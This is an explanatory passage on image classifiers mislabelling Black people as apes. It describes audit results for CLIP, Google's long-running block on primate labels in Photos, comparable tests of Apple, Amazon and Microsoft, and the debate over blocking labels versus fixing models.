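*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested CLIP again, along with models trained on LAION. The models gave a non-human label to between 0 and 1 percent of about 11,000 FairFace portraits, and the rate for both of OpenAI's models rounded to 0. The seven racial groups were about the same size, so a total below 0.5 percent means no group's rate can have been above roughly 3.5 percent. OpenAI had reported 14 percent for Black people four years earlier. CLIP had not been retrained in the meantime, so the change probably comes mostly from the labels and the scoring.

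The same study tested a correction that removed information about race and sex from the text side of the comparison. With this correction, one version of CLIP gave men and women crime labels at nearly equal rates, but the share of all portraits with such a label rose from 8 to 28 percent. In one LAION model, non-human labels rose from 0 to 3.4 percent.

The study is from 2025, but the models it tested are several years older. There seems to be no published test of how often the image models of 2025 and 2026 label people as apes, and the older rates should not be used as estimates for them. Many newer models write a description instead of choosing a label from a list, so a test would have to collect descriptions of many people with different skin tones and count how often they mention an ape.

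## Blocking the label instead of correcting the model, 2015 to 2026

A company can hide an insulting label from users without improving its classifier. Google did this in 2015 when it removed the "gorilla" label from Google Photos. Journalists tested the app in 2018 and 2023, and by the second test the block covered more animals.

### WIRED's tests in 2018

For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), WIRED loaded 40,000 images, including many of animals, into Google Photos. The app found pandas and poodles but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well. Capuchin and colobus monkeys also came up, as long as the search left out the word "monkey".

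The reporters then uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas. Searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo" still returned some of them. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had censored "gorilla" in searches and image tags after the 2015 incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

The spokesperson said image labelling was "still early" and "nowhere near perfect". New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) called the block a "shoddy work-around" and suggested that a proper repair might not be worth the time and money to Google. According to WIRED, the company did let some of its other image software detect gorillas, so it had chosen to block the label in Photos specifically. But guaranteeing that the software will never apply the word to a person is much harder than recognising a gorilla in a photo of one, which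 is fairly easy.

### The New York Times' test in 2023

The New York Times tested Google Photos with only 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals. It found no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and this time no baboons or orangutans either. The only primates it recognised were lemurs, which are less closely related to humans than apes are.

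Even with so few images, chance is unlikely to explain why the app missed a baboon, because its failures were concentrated among monkeys and apes. Michael Marconi, a Google spokesman, also told the newspaper that the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Google had therefore almost certainly widened the block since 2018, though it did not say when or why. Someone may have noticed that "orangutan" is as insulting as "gorilla" on a photo of a person, or Google may have caught another mistake by the software internally.

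Widening the block also made the software harder to check. In 2018 an outsider could have uploaded several thousand portraits, searched for "orangutan" and counted how many people came up. By 2023 the same search would have returned nothing, even if the classifier confused many people with orangutans. The searches for apes in the two tests show that the block worked, but not whether Google still needed it.

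The newspaper also tried Google Lens, which searches the web using a photo. Lens suggested a likely breed for a dog but did not name a gorilla, chimpanzee, baboon or orangutan. It showed only pictures it rated as similar, which for the gorilla were other gorillas. The Times took this as a sign that the technology recognises the animal and that Google is afraid to label it. That seems right, but Lens could still occasionally match a person with a gorilla.

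### Apple, Amazon and Microsoft

In the 2023 test, Apple Photos gave much the same results as Google Photos, finding other animals but not most primates. A search for "gorilla" did return pictures that contained the word itself, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. This suggests that Apple had suppressed the image label rather than the search term, since blocking the term would have hidden the tape too.

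Apple declined to comment, so it has not confirmed that it did this on purpose. The gap had existed since at least 2019. *Suggested searches in Apple Photos*, a blog post from that year, describes a search for "gorilla" that found nothing, though the blogger's collection included photos of gorillas. An iPhone user also complained on Apple's support forum that year that the software could not find monkeys.

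The other two services had different problems. A search for gorillas in Amazon Photos brought up a range of primates, and searches for other animals were similarly loose. Microsoft's OneDrive found nothing for any animal. Business 2 Community reported that Amazon and Microsoft had also disabled the gorilla label, but these results do not support that, because Amazon Photos showed apes and OneDrive failed just as badly on animals that nobody had a reason to block.

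Blocking ape names also doesn't stop software from applying other animal labels to people. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana, among the results. He had edited the black-and-white portrait to bring out her dark skin against her white shirt, and he thinks this probably confused the software. Her closed eyes and the hand against her head could also have made her face harder to detect. The search returned only one of several pictures of her, so it is weak evidence about how the software treats Black people in general.

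The portrait of Damien's grandmother that appears when he searches for dogs is much better evidence about the limits of blocking. Apple can hide "gorilla" and few customers will notice, but it can hardly hide "dog". Damien asked instead for a way to tell the phone that a result was wrong, and for the option of sending the picture to Apple to help train its software. Unless he can mark the result as wrong, his grandmother will appear in every search for dogs until he deletes the portrait. The same problem arose with the labels "Animal" and "Mammal" when Kayser-Bril tested cartoon characters, and a list of ape names would not catch those labels.

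### Google Photos search in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published test of primate searches in Google Photos from 2025 or 2026, although Google has changed the search a great deal since the 2023 test. In *Ask Photos*, Selier (2024) announced a version of the search that uses Google's Gemini models and accepts questions in ordinary language. It first turns the question into a plan and searches for relevant keywords and concepts. Gemini then examines the photos the search returns, and Ask Photos writes an answer and chooses which photos to show.

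An old block could survive in a system like this. If the first step still relied on the blocked labels, it might not pass gorilla photos to Gemini when a user searched for "gorilla". It might pass them when a user asked about a trip to the zoo, and Gemini could then name the animal unless another safeguard stopped it. Google has not explained which of these happens. Its pages *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* and *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* list no blocked words, though the second says the company's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI applies.

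Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block on the label could cause that, but so could a bad search. Shah lists this problem with several others, including a user's complaint that they could no longer search for text inside images.

There is better evidence that Google still blocks some searches, in this case for cannabis. In August 2026 Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that a Reddit user got no results for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints". Ask Photos refused the searches, and the user said that the older keyword search failed too. "Hemp" brought up the expected pictures, much as "capuchin" had worked in 2018 when "capuchin monkey" did not. "Beer" and "cigarette" also worked. The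 report relies mainly on one user, and Google had not responded when it came out. It is not evidence that "gorilla" is still blocked.

### The argument over blocking

Marconi defended Google's decision to block the label, saying that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded the company's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the 2015 error, agreed with removing the label "at least for a while". She asked people to weigh how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the damage of repeating a racist stereotype. She said that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will turn up.

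The number of photos makes her point stronger. According to Selier, people were uploading more than 6 billion photos to Google Photos every day in 2024. Suppose that the software wrongly labelled a person as a gorilla in just one photo out of every 100 million:

6,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 60 wrong labels a day

That is about 22,000 a year. To get down to one a day, Google would need an error rate of one in 6 billion.

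Sixty wrong labels could insult fewer than sixty users. Google said that nearly half a billion people searched their photos every month in 2024, but presumably very few of them typed "gorilla". Users would not see many of the wrong labels unless the app made folders from them, as it did for Jacky Alciné in 2015. Errors also cluster, as they did in Alciné's folder, so all of a day's errors could easily come from one person's pictures.

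The error rate of one in 100 million is only an assumption, and it would be very hard to verify. At that rate, a test on 300 million photos would produce three errors on average, but would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing none. Google would therefore need to test roughly 300 million photos without a mistake to be fairly confident that the real rate was lower. The published tests of other models used thousands or tens of thousands of pictures. This is a good reason for Google to be cautious about bringing the label back, even if its software has improved enormously.

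Critics worry more about what the block conceals than about losing the label. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist who studies image software, asked in The New York Times, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" He suspected that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it. His question matters more outside photo albums, because a photo app can decline to name what it detects with little harm, while a self-driving car has to react to whatever is in front of it. He had told WIRED five years earlier that it was "very hard to model everything your system is going to see once it's live".

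Abeba Birhane, who led the audits of LAION, went further. In a tweet that Business 2 Community reproduced, she wrote that Google and Apple had "simply removed" the animals from their categories and had not addressed the root cause. The evidence does not establish this. Marconi said that Google had improved its technology by working with experts and "diversifying our image datasets", and the block does not disprove this. But he gave no figures, and the Times pointed out that Google had never let users judge the improvements. Kayser-Bril reached the same conclusion as Birhane about Google, partly because of the cartoon test. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, called the test's result "unacceptable" and said that several teams were investigating.

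Collecting better training data can also raise ethical problems. In 2019 Google wanted more dark-skinned faces to improve a face recognition feature for Android phones, and the contractors it hired reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing". It is a reason to collect photos more carefully while still improving the data.

Mitchell and the critics could both be right, since she was discussing whether users should see the label and they were discussing whether the software still makes the mistake. Google could have kept "gorilla" hidden and published regular tests of how often its classifier confused people with apes, with separate results for different skin tones. Critics could then have checked whether the classifier was improving, at no loss to users. Google could also have said what test result would be good enough to restore the label.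 Mitchell supported the block "at least for a while", and it had been in place for eight years when the Times ran its test.

### Google's and Facebook's remedies

Like Google's block, Facebook's shutdown of its topic recommendation feature in 2021 left it unclear whether anyone had corrected the software. Outsiders could no longer test Facebook's feature once it was off, but anyone with a photo of a gorilla can check Google's block by searching for the photo. Journalists did this and found that the block had lasted and expanded.

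| | Google Photos, 2015 | Facebook, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| How the error surfaced | A user tweeted a screenshot of his folders | A former employee tweeted a friend's screenshot |
| Speed of response | Google replied within about two hours and removed the label within a day or two | Facebook apologised and announced the shutdown the day after the tweet |
| What the company switched off | The "gorilla" label, and later all monkey and ape labels | The entire topic recommendation feature |
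| What users lost | The ability to search for monkeys and apes by name | An occasional question about which videos they wanted |
| What the company disclosed | Some technical causes in 2015, four blocked words in 2018 and its reason for the block in 2023, but no error rates | An "algorithmic error", but no specific cause, number of viewers or known result of its investigation |
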